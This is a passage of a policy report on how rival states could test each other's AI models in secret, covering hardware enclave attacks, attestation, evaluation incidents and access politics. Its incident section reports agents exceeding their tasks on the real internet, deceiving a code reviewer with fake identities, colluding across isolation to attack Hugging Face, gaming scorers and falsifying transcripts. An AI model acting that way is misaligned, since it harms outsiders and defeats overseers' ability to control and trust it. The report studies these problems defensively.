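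The attacks concern Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server). Nvidia's GPU protection also depends on an enclave in the processor beside the GPU, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

### Attacks that require opening the server

The first two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. KU Leuven says its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham built the Battering RAM device for less than 50 euros and used it against both Intel and AMD processors. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked Intel's SGX. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the two teams' devices cost between $50 and $1,000. Intel (2025) acknowledged that both methods could expose the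 keys SGX uses for attestation.

The TEE.fail attack followed in October 2025 and worked on DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they built their equipment from secondhand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated, officially trusted Intel machine, which let them certify any ordinary computer as a genuine enclave. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own while running GPU work without protection, and recovered a secret key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack and notes that the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

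For states A and B, a forged attestation could be worse than a leak from one machine. The institute would find the signature valid and send its 2,000 questions to a computer that state A could read. The company could lose its weights in the same way to a computer in state B. The stolen key could come from a server other than the one chosen for the test.

The newest physical attack, DDRop, appeared in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that an attacker can install in minutes. The device runs at normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment was easier to notice because it was bulky and slowed the memory. The attack interfered with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and forged attestation on TDX. Besides physical access, the attacker again needs control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New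 DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

*Confidential LLM Inference* notes that the H100 GPU does not encrypt its own memory and that direct links between H100s are also unprotected. The model's weights are therefore readable in the GPU's memory. That memory is sealed into the same package as the chip, so reaching it should take much more skill than fitting a device to a server's memory slot. Nvidia's next generation encrypts both the memory and the links.

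Intel and AMD replied to the 2025 attacks that they had never promised their products would stop someone with physical access. Intel had already published this limit in 2021. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and told customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

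The limit comes partly from a design choice. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up a stronger form of encryption, used in its older consumer chips, to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. AI models need the extra room. Intel has indicated that it cannot restore the stronger form by updating existing processors, although it offers an optional mode on recent chips that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD has been more flexible in another case, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates against a physical attack that the company also considered outside its promises.

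### Attacks through software alone

A host can do some damage without opening the server. In 2026 researchers published several attacks that require control only of the software beneath the customer's virtual machine, which every cloud host has. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes one against AMD that, according to Tom's Hardware, had a 100% success rate. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a related attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), *SKYFALL* and *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describe others.

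| Attack | Product | What the host could do | Forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory | Yes |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory | Yes |
| BadFuse (Shen and Qin) | AMD SEV-SNP on third-generation EPYC chips | Copy the secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Yes |
| SKYFALL | AMD SEV-SNP | Recover data from a protected virtual machine | Not shown |
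| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Reconstruct users' prompts to a language model | No |

Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and the institute could reject a chip whose attestation report showed an older version. BadFuse defeats this check on the affected chips, because anyone who copies the secret can forge a report showing any version. AMD told Shen and Qin that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw the company had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing, because updates cannot change the part of the chip that contains the flaw. States A and B could exclude that generation of chips.

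TDXRay threatens the institute most directly because it leaks prompts, which in a model test are the secret questions. The leak happens on the CPU, while a program converts the text into the numbers the model reads, so the GPU's protection does not help. Hornetz and colleagues tested three generations of Intel server chips and warned Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in November 2025. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent such leaks by writing the software inside the enclave more carefully. The researchers built a safer version of the conversion program and found the slowdown acceptable.

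In a test between rivals, however, that program would normally be part of the company's inference code. A company that wanted the questions could leave the weakness in and blame an oversight. The institute would do better to supply its own conversion program, or to convert its questions at home and upload only the numbers. This would require the company to reveal how its model divides text, which is a fairly small secret.

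### Why a rival host is a harder case

A bank that rents a cloud server can accept the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks. The cloud company guards its buildings, would lose customers if its staff tampered with machines, and rarely has much use for one customer's data. Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers designed server enclaves for this setting, but many users adopt them to avoid trusting whoever runs the machine.

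States A and B would rely on enclaves in the second way. If state A hosted the test, it would know which machine held the questions and when. It could give its technicians as much time as they needed and order them to keep quiet. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, and names government surveillance as one way an attacker might reach a server.

The low price of the equipment matters less here than in commerce, because a state could have afforded $170,000. It matters more to A and B that the attacks worked on up-to-date machines and that the manufacturers do not promise to prevent such attacks.

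State A might not need to attack the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and each controls the keys that certify its chips. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that the manufacturer knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret from which the key is derived. If state A were the United States, it could try to order a manufacturer to certify an ordinary computer as an enclave. The laboratory attacks are not evidence that any government has done this, but the institute could not detect the false certification from the attestation report, because the signature would be genuine. If the United States were neither A nor B, both states would have to trust it not to give such an order.

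Laboratory work also cannot show how often real adversaries succeed. Researchers choose their machines, can try as often as they like and publish what works. A thief in a guarded data centre might get one hurried attempt and fail. But intelligence services may know unpublished methods, and a theft that leaves no trace will not appear in any record. States A and B therefore know that a host with the machine and modest equipment can cause a leak, but they cannot estimate how likely one is.

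### Guarding the machine

One proposal is to put the server in a third country, state C. Suitable data centres exist, though both pilots used ordinary commercial clouds. Neither rival would then hold the machine, but state C would have the physical access that made state A dangerous. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers it extremely difficult to find a third party that all major powers would trust to carry out inspections. Hosting requires less trust than inspecting, because state C would only need to keep people away from the server and would not see any secrets. Even so, state C might favour one side, or one side might bribe a technician. The American manufacturers would also still hold the keys that certify the chips.

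The institute would also need to know that its questions were really going to state C. Attestation identifies the software a machine is running, but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. None of seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection prevented such relay attacks. Sakurai argues that the better methods fail only if a secret key leaks, which in his analysis requires a physical attack. This is less reassuring for A and B than for a cloud customer.

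Sakurai proposes that a machine's owner sign a certificate for the chip's unique identification number. The institute would then accept attestation only from that chip, so it would reject a report forged with a key stolen from another chip. His prototype adds a few milliseconds to the check, and Intel already offers a similar scheme for its own products. Both schemes assume that the owner keeps attackers out. The institute would learn from state A's certificate only that its questions were on state A's machine.

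The two states could adapt the idea by signing the certificate jointly, after their staff had watched each other install the chip and seal the server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance already runs a similar scheme, a shared registry that links chips to locations. Sakurai says that its safeguards include visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and that adding a machine takes a majority vote. In a registry run by two rival states, both would have to agree to each addition. The alliance shows that organisations can share this work, but it has not had to keep a hostile government away from a machine in that government's own territory.

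Joint custody would also need seals and cameras, as in nuclear inspections. Even a very reliable camera leaves gaps. One that worked 99.99% of the time would, over 30 days, miss

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.0001 ≈ 4.3 minutes,

which is longer than Schneier's three minutes for TEE.fail. A seal would cover the gap if nobody could open and replace it without leaving a mark.

Seals would not stop Fabricked or the other software attacks, so joint custody would have to include the software that runs the server. The two states would be better placed to arrange this than an ordinary cloud customer, because they could reserve a server for the test, approve every program on it and remove any remote management tools. All of these attacks would be much harder for a host that could not open the case or change the software.

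All this protection might start too late, because a thief could copy a chip's key months or years before the chip is installed and use it afterwards. Someone called Elod raised this problem in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum. Elod asked whether an audit followed by physical sealing would be enough, and got no reply. Sakurai mentions that owners of some Intel machines can reset the information that might help someone forge reports. The two states would want to carry out the reset together just before sealing the case, and to use new chips.

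### Choosing the chips

The two states could already guard against tampering with a particular chip by picking their processor at random from a large commercial stock. This would not protect them from TEE.fail or DDRop, which exploit the design of whole product lines, so any chip they picked would be as vulnerable as the rest. It also would not protect them from a manufacturer that can certify false machines.

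Another idea is to run the test on two makers' chips side by side. The hardware exists, but neither pilot tried this. Suppose that each machine has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If A and B accept a score only when both machines agree, the chance that someone can fake it falls to

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1%. However, both machines need the questions and the weights, so the chance that at least one can leak them rises to

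1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

or 19%. The second machine makes the score more trustworthy and the secrets less safe.

The real figures would be worse if the same attack worked on both chips, as TEE.fail and DDRop did on Intel and AMD. Intel and AMD are also subject to the same government. Using one chip from each rival state would make it harder for either state to fake a score alone, but each side's secrets would then pass through a processor made in the other's territory. Cryptographers can divide a calculation so that neither machine holds the whole input, but for a large model this takes far more computing than an enclave does.

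### Hardware built for verification

The 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would replace the ordinary server with equipment designed for use between rivals. An AI chip, all its memory and a small "guarantee processor" would share a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would control what enters and leaves, and could sign statements about what the AI chip had done. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate system would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure undetected before fitting a device to the memory, as in TEE.fail.

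This is a design, and its central requirement is unusually demanding because the enclosure must resist a determined state that can keep it for years. Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version is technically feasible but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists, lists protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges.

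The proposal would also make the design fully open, so experts from A and B could look for flaws. They would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The proposal therefore calls for monitoring the production of the enclosures and guarantee processors until every party is satisfied. The guarantee processor could be much simpler than the AI chip, which would make joint inspection more realistic. A rival's inspectors would still have to enter the factories.

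States would also have to negotiate control over the finished devices. The proposal suggests that the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless its owner regularly installed an update, for example every three months, and that a group of states could set the rules. If A and B both had to approve each update, either could delay the repair of a flaw that it was secretly using. The other would then have to choose between running the flawed version and letting the machines stop.

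## Incidents in which the tested model acted on its surroundings

Many evaluations now test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Unlike a census file or a model that only answers biology questions, an agent can run programs, change files and contact people during the test. Evaluators therefore usually put it in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. To test an agent, states A and B would need both a sandbox to keep the model in and a hardware enclave to keep observers out.

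### The UK AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK AISI, by then called the AI Security Institute, was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that in ten runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

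| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but these figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The other five models had about nine runs each, and a model that never went beyond its task in nine runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level. The runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left for them.

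In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities to pressure the project's code reviewer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The reviewer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and left instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

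The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so none of them broke out of the sandbox. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its task. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were complete. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

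The institute in state B would also have reason to worry that such behaviour could reveal the state's secrets. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. If that challenge had been one of state B's secrets, the model could have given it away even though nobody at the company had seen it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, intending to keep the agents fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models.

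METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to pass. Their written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The incident was extreme in scale, but cheating is common. In July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and The Decoder says METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

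Faulty tasks contributed to both July incidents, and keeping tasks secret from the developer would make such faults harder to catch. An evaluator can normally ask the developer's engineers why a model keeps failing a task. The institute in state B could not do this without showing them the task, so it would have to prove at home, perhaps with another model, that every task had a legitimate solution.

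Some of OpenAI's agents also falsified parts of their own records. METR found small alterations of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Attestation would not detect them, because the approved program could correctly sign a transcript that the agent had already changed. States A and B would have to keep the log somewhere the agent could not reach. They would also have to test that barrier before relying on it, because OpenAI had intended its agents to be isolated too.

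### What AISI changed

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, although the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August:

- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify instead of granting by default.
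- Monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions.
- A review of how it designs tests and their environments, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task.

AISI described this as the first phase of continuing work and said it could resume most of its evaluations. It had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Later in October, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI moved in the same direction, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation.

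Live monitoring is hard to combine with a double-blind test, because the monitor has to read what the agent is doing. The monitor would have to be a program that both sides had approved, running inside the enclave and able to stop the test without revealing what it had read. It might also miss things. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

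Detecting an incident afterwards would help A and B less than it helped AISI. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warning that detection after an incident is not enough. AISI could at least work with GitHub, where the code had appeared, to remove what the agents had left behind, but nobody can make a rival forget a secret question they have read.

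### Which tests fit in a sealed environment

Evaluators want to give agents tools, long runs and network access, because an agent without them may seem less capable than it is. AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. An enclave, however, is easiest to secure when it runs a short, approved program on fixed inputs with no outside connection.

A set of questions suits an enclave well, because the model needs only to read text and write text. Simulated networks can also work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest cyber range, which has no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the newer model's record as 12 successes in 12 attempts. The fastest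 took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If an enclave slowed this run by 6.7%, as Pour Demain measured for another model in normal use, it would add

318 minutes × 0.067 ≈ 21 minutes.

A simulation can clearly distinguish between models, and the length of the runs doesn't necessarily rule out using an enclave. But the simulation leaves out much of a real attack. Thesis9 points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

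Simulated networks would, however, take much longer to approve than a list of questions. A company network contains many machines, each with its own software, and engineers from state A would want to know that none of it could send the weights out. The institute would also have to load in advance every tool the agent might need. If it left one out, the agent might fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

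Simulations can reveal some kinds of misconduct, but sealed tests are better at measuring known dangers than at discovering new ones. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI already knew to look for such attacks because it had seen Mythos 5 attempt one in July. An agent in a sealed environment can write to a fictional software reviewer only if someone has thought to include one.

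Tests of how an agent deals with the outside world, such as how it treats strangers who have not agreed to take part or whether it can earn money from real customers, lose much of their meaning in an enclave. Actors and imitation websites can replace some of this, but the institute would then learn how the agent behaves towards people and sites that its staff had imagined.

One compromise is to allow a few approved websites. This would make the test more realistic, but secrets could also leak through each site. A single web request can carry one of the institute's questions, and an agent that types its task into a search engine reveals the task without intending to. A saved copy of part of the web would be safer, though it would soon be out of date.

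Isolation also prevents some accidents unrelated to secrecy. In another OpenAI test, according to Hexnode, a setup mistake let a model attack a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. The model could not have reached the real website from a simulation with no outside connection.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Simulated tests are useful only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. Detectors had already found more awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview than its written reasoning showed. The later work on the July incident raised the same problem. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two explanations are better training and greater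 awareness of being tested.

An agent can also find out who is testing it. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, into a sandbox with countermeasures meant to prevent this. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In a test between rivals, the company could train its model to behave especially well whenever it found signs of state B's institute. The company could also learn the names of the institute's staff from a transcript it later received.

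Whether an enclave makes a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested depends on the kind of test. A biology question is the same text inside or outside an enclave, so the enclave adds no clue. An agent, however, can explore its surroundings and may notice that the network has no outside connections, that the websites never change and that nobody else is using the system. These clues probably make a test easier to recognise, but the double-blind pilots used prompts instead of agents, so they provide no evidence on this.

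Even though AISI's agents were connected to the real internet, AISI could not say when they understood that they were acting on the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional scenario. An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. In an enclave this mistake would harm nobody, but the institute might overestimate the danger the agent poses.

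States A and B could measure part of the effect before a real test by giving a public model two versions of the same simulated task, one with obvious signs of isolation and one with convincing imitations of outside activity, and comparing its behaviour. If companies begin serving ordinary customers from enclaves, signs of an enclave will be weaker evidence that a model is being tested.

### Who answers for damage

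After the July incident, both developers pointed to the conditions of the test. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the prompts had not specifically restricted how the agents used the internet, and that AISI had tested the models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but noted that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Each of these statements is reasonable, and if the malicious code had done damage, a court would have had to decide how to divide the blame.

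Responsibility is easier to assign when one company both develops and tests a model. OpenAI did both in the test during which its models attacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In August, Kolochenko, quoted by the security company ImmuniWeb, had predicted large civil claims over damage by AI agents and possibly criminal charges against AI companies or their executives.

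Suppose instead that a model from state A, working on a task set by the institute in state B, damages a hospital's computers from a server in state C. The company could blame the institute for removing the safeguards, and the institute could blame the company for how it trained the model. The host could say that encryption kept it from seeing anything. The hospital might have to sue in three countries, and its claim against a government institute might fail because courts usually do not hear suits against foreign states over their official acts.

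It would also be hard to establish what had happened. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its judgements, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigator trusted by both A and B would need at least as much access.

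The enclave might already have destroyed the evidence, because erasing the memory key at the end of a test also makes the transcripts unreadable. A and B could keep an encrypted copy that opens only with a key from each of them, but the side at fault could refuse to supply its key. They could reduce that temptation by agreeing beforehand that a refusal counts as accepting liability, and by paying into a fund that compensates victims before anyone decides who was to blame.

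They would also need a way to warn each other immediately. If an agent that state B was testing attacked a company in state A, the attack would look to the victim like a hostile operation by state B. AISI's agents were active for three days before anyone noticed, and a government under attack from a rival might respond in less time.

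## The record of which governments get to test

Governments that test foreign AI models have mostly relied on the developer's goodwill or used weights that anyone could download. Britain's AISI has had unusually deep access to American models, but in September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new ones back.

### Britain's early access to American models

At the AI safety summit Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers made a voluntary agreement to let governments test their models before release. About a year later, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch.

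Anthropic went further than that. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers internal security information and non-public versions of its models at several stages of development. It said the researchers had also tried to get around early safeguards, and that it had changed its defences in response. The researchers worked with Anthropic more as colleagues than as inspectors, a relationship that would be hard to reproduce between states A and B.

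On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Mythos uses the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined AISI's involvement while giving similar American organisations access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, and that the decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

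Anthropic announced only that the model was available to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access, without explaining why AISI had to wait. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations, yet AISI had tested it.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, that the developers were American companies, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.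 Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to them.

Nothing public connects the refusal to the July incident, in which Mythos 5 agents acted against real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Anthropic might still have had its own reasons for caution, since AISI had disclosed the incident only weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations in response. But the White House request fits better with Anthropic's remark about working with the government.

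On 11 October, 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI could still test the model, but it had lost the chance to find weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before launch.

A hardware enclave would probably not have prevented this dispute. It could have kept the weights from AISI, but the official's stated concern was that the United States should have time to protect its systems first. Britain would have learned something about what the model could do to those systems even from a bare score on a hacking test. If state A had the same concern about state B, their agreement could give state A a fixed period to test each model first. Without a deadline, state A could keep reviewing until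 the model was out of date.

The developers' consent may also no longer be enough. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide who could use their most powerful models, but that by July the administration was choosing which companies and other bodies could. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The request about AISI suggests that approving a release and asking a company to wait may differ little in practice.

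### Joint exercises and a legal right of access

AISIs from several countries have also tested models together. In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, the EU and others formed an international network of AISIs, without China. For its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 to compare safety in ten languages. In another exercise, in 2025, members tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

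These exercises were mainly about testing methods. Two institutes can test the same model and get different results because they word the questions differently or allow the model a different number of attempts. States A and B would need to settle such details before agreeing on what a score means, and they could start as the network did, with models whose weights are public. But the network's members shared their tests, so the exercises gave them no practice in hiding questions from a partner. Singapore's AISI later got some in Google's double-blind pilot.

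The EU does not have to rely on goodwill. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be

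0.03 × 20 billion = 600 million euros.

The law covers models that developers offer in the EU, so it would not clearly apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. Developers have reason to comply because they want European customers, much as Huawei accepted the Banbury centre because it wanted British ones. China would have less leverage over the leading American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), so they would have few sales there to lose under a similar Chinese law.

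### Chinese models that anyone can download

The United States has already tested Chinese models without asking permission. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%.

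The US Commerce Secretary presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI, which gives Chinese developers a reason to fear that an American test would be used to argue for excluding them from markets. The company in state A might have the same fear about the institute in state B. The Secretary's warning doesn't make the figures wrong, and other researchers can repeat much of the work because the weights are public.

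Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk analysis that compared Chinese models with some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its researchers could test the American models only through the companies' ordinary interfaces.

The two sides thus start from very different positions:

| | A US institute testing an open Chinese model | A Chinese institute testing a closed US model |
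|---|---|---|
| Needs the developer's consent | No | Yes |
| Can inspect and alter the weights | Yes | No |
| Can keep its questions secret | Yes, on its own machines | Not through the ordinary interface |
| Can test before release | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |

An American institute can download a published Chinese model and test it with white-box access for as long as it wants, without an enclave. China therefore has little to offer the United States by opening its published models to inspection, but it would gain a great deal from access to closed American ones. A simple exchange of tests would favour China, and American officials would have good reason to ask for something more.

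China could still offer access before release. This would be especially useful for open models, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the Chinese company later discovers that the model helps people make weapons. An American company that discovers this about its closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Testing an open model a month before release might let an American institute prevent that harm rather than only measure it afterwards.

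An American test of a Chinese open-weight model before its release would require the same protections as a test of a closed model, because the Chinese company would be showing its weights to a rival before deciding whether to publish them. The company might also fear that the United States would exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor. China could offer tests of models that its companies use internally and never publish, but the United States would first need to know that those models existed.

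The imbalance could shrink if China closed its leading models or the United States released more open ones. Closing them would conflict with China's strategy of getting as many people as possible around the world to use its models. ABC News quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States needs more open models to counter China's. An open American model could give Chinese evaluators the access that CAISI had to DeepSeek, though its developer would probably keep its most capable model closed.

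The two governments might instead exchange tests for concessions on other issues. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the treatment of open models, Chinese access to American models and controls on chip exports among the issues that the talks need to settle. Negotiating these together with testing would give each side more to trade, but a dispute about chips could then halt the tests.

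### Assessors inside the companies

A developer can let outsiders work alongside its staff instead of sealing the model in a machine. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each working within an agreed scope.

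The companies made different promises about publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's wording seems to let it redact more, because much of the information inside an AI company is confidential, but how much each company actually removes will matter more than the wording.

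Embedded assessors can do several things that an enclave makes difficult. They can ask engineers why a test keeps failing, follow up an unexpected result and see the company's unreleased models. They may also notice if the company tested one model and deployed another.

Such access depends on trust that states A and B do not have in each other. State A would be unlikely to admit six employees of state B's institute on these terms.

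A more plausible arrangement would have state A's independent assessors report to state B. The company would face less risk, but the institute would have to trust people who live under state A's laws and may depend on state A's companies for access. METR, for instance, accepted credits for using OpenAI's models during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The institute would also struggle to judge a redacted report. If the company removed three pages as trade secrets, the institute could not tell whether they described a training technique or a dangerous result.

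Combining the two methods could address a weakness in each. Assessors inside the company could confirm that the enclave held the model the company planned to release, while the institute ran its secret questions without showing them to the assessors. However, a false report from the assessors could still lead the institute to test the wrong model.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

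After President Trump visited China in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and President Xi had agreed to try again to hold talks on AI between their governments. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in that round of trade talks the countries' first dialogue on the subject.

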